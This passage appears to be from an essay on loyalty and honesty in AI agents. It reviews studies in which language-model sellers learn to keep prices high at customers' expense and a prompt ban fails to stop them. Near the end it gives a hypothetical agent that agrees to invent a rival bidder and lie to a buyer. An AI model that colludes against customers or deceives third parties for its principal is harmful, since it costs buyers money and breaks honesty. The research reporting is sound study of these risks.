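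The learning rule did not make the sellers collude in every setting. When they gave little weight to future profits (a δ of 0.35 instead of 0.95), Δ fell to 0.16, and most of that could have come from the limited set of prices they could choose. Sellers with no memory of past prices, and so no way to punish anyone, also priced almost competitively. "Collusive" therefore describes the learned policies more accurately than it describes the learning rule.

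More recent algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a newer kind of learning algorithm could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, the sellers had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Where high prices lacked such punishments, a seller could typically have gained only hundredths of a percent by cutting them. Calvano and colleagues would call high prices collusion only if rewards and punishments sustain them, but customers pay them either way.

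Language models need far less time because they don't have to learn the game from scratch. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers competed for 200 periods, each run by a small language model told to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05, so full collusion would raise the price by about 54%. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a Δ of 0.79, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.72 and DeepSeek's model 0.24. GPT-5 Nano's sellers earned no more than they would have under competition, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

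In markets that mixed the models, Gemini started with the highest prices. Once prices had settled, it responded to only about one in five new price cuts by cutting its own price. Its rivals priced a few cents below it, and it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek. Gemini was supposed to be working for its own firm, though its steadiness, viewed alone, could look like loyalty to the other sellers.

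Lee concludes that collusion is "a property of the model", which fits an experiment that gave all the models the same prompt and the same kind of information. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) instead varied the models' setup in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Agents that saw the full recent history of prices, including their rivals', and chose a price every period could keep prices high when they played each other. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and, every 25 periods, chose a range of prices with a probability for each moved towards competitive prices.

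These set-ups differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. But the results suggest that a tendency to collude depends on the set-up as well as the model, and that a regulator who examined only the model and its prompt could miss it. Changing the prompt may also fail to stop collusion. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an outside enforcement system reduced collusion between language models, but a ban written into the prompt did not.

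Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a particular legal meaning. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), current legal theory focuses on explicit agreements, so sellers who reach the same prices without one are acting legally. Whether their conduct is loyal is a separate question, and customers may lose even if it is both legal and loyal.

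### Honest to one party and dishonest to another

Honesty can also serve one party at another's expense. In Howard and Laskowski's example, an accountant promises her boss that she will lie to the auditors, and then does so. She is honest if the test is whether she keeps her promises, as in the 2018 study, but dishonest if the test is whether she believes what she says. Her boss relies on the rules of promising, while the auditors rely on the rules of assertion.

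Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that one statement can be honest to one listener and dishonest to another, even under a single set of rules. For example, Bella always arrives fifteen minutes late when she goes climbing with Moritz and Kin. Moritz tells them both to meet at 16:15, and Kin knows from an earlier conversation that he means 16:30. Moritz has been honest with Kin but has misled Bella with the same words.

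An AI agent can easily end up in the accountant's position. If a seller tells her agent to invent a rival bidder and it agrees, it can keep its word to her only by lying to the buyer. The buyer therefore couldn't use a high score for keeping promises to judge whether to believe the agent.

Anyone who calls an algorithm honest or loyal therefore needs to say which part or version of it they mean, and toward whom. S#'s message generator could be called honest with its partner about its plans, and its selection rule could be said to keep it loyal to a partner who refuses an unfair deal. In Lee's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 as a seller, with that prompt and that record of past prices, could be said to cooperate steadily with other sellers at their customers' expense.
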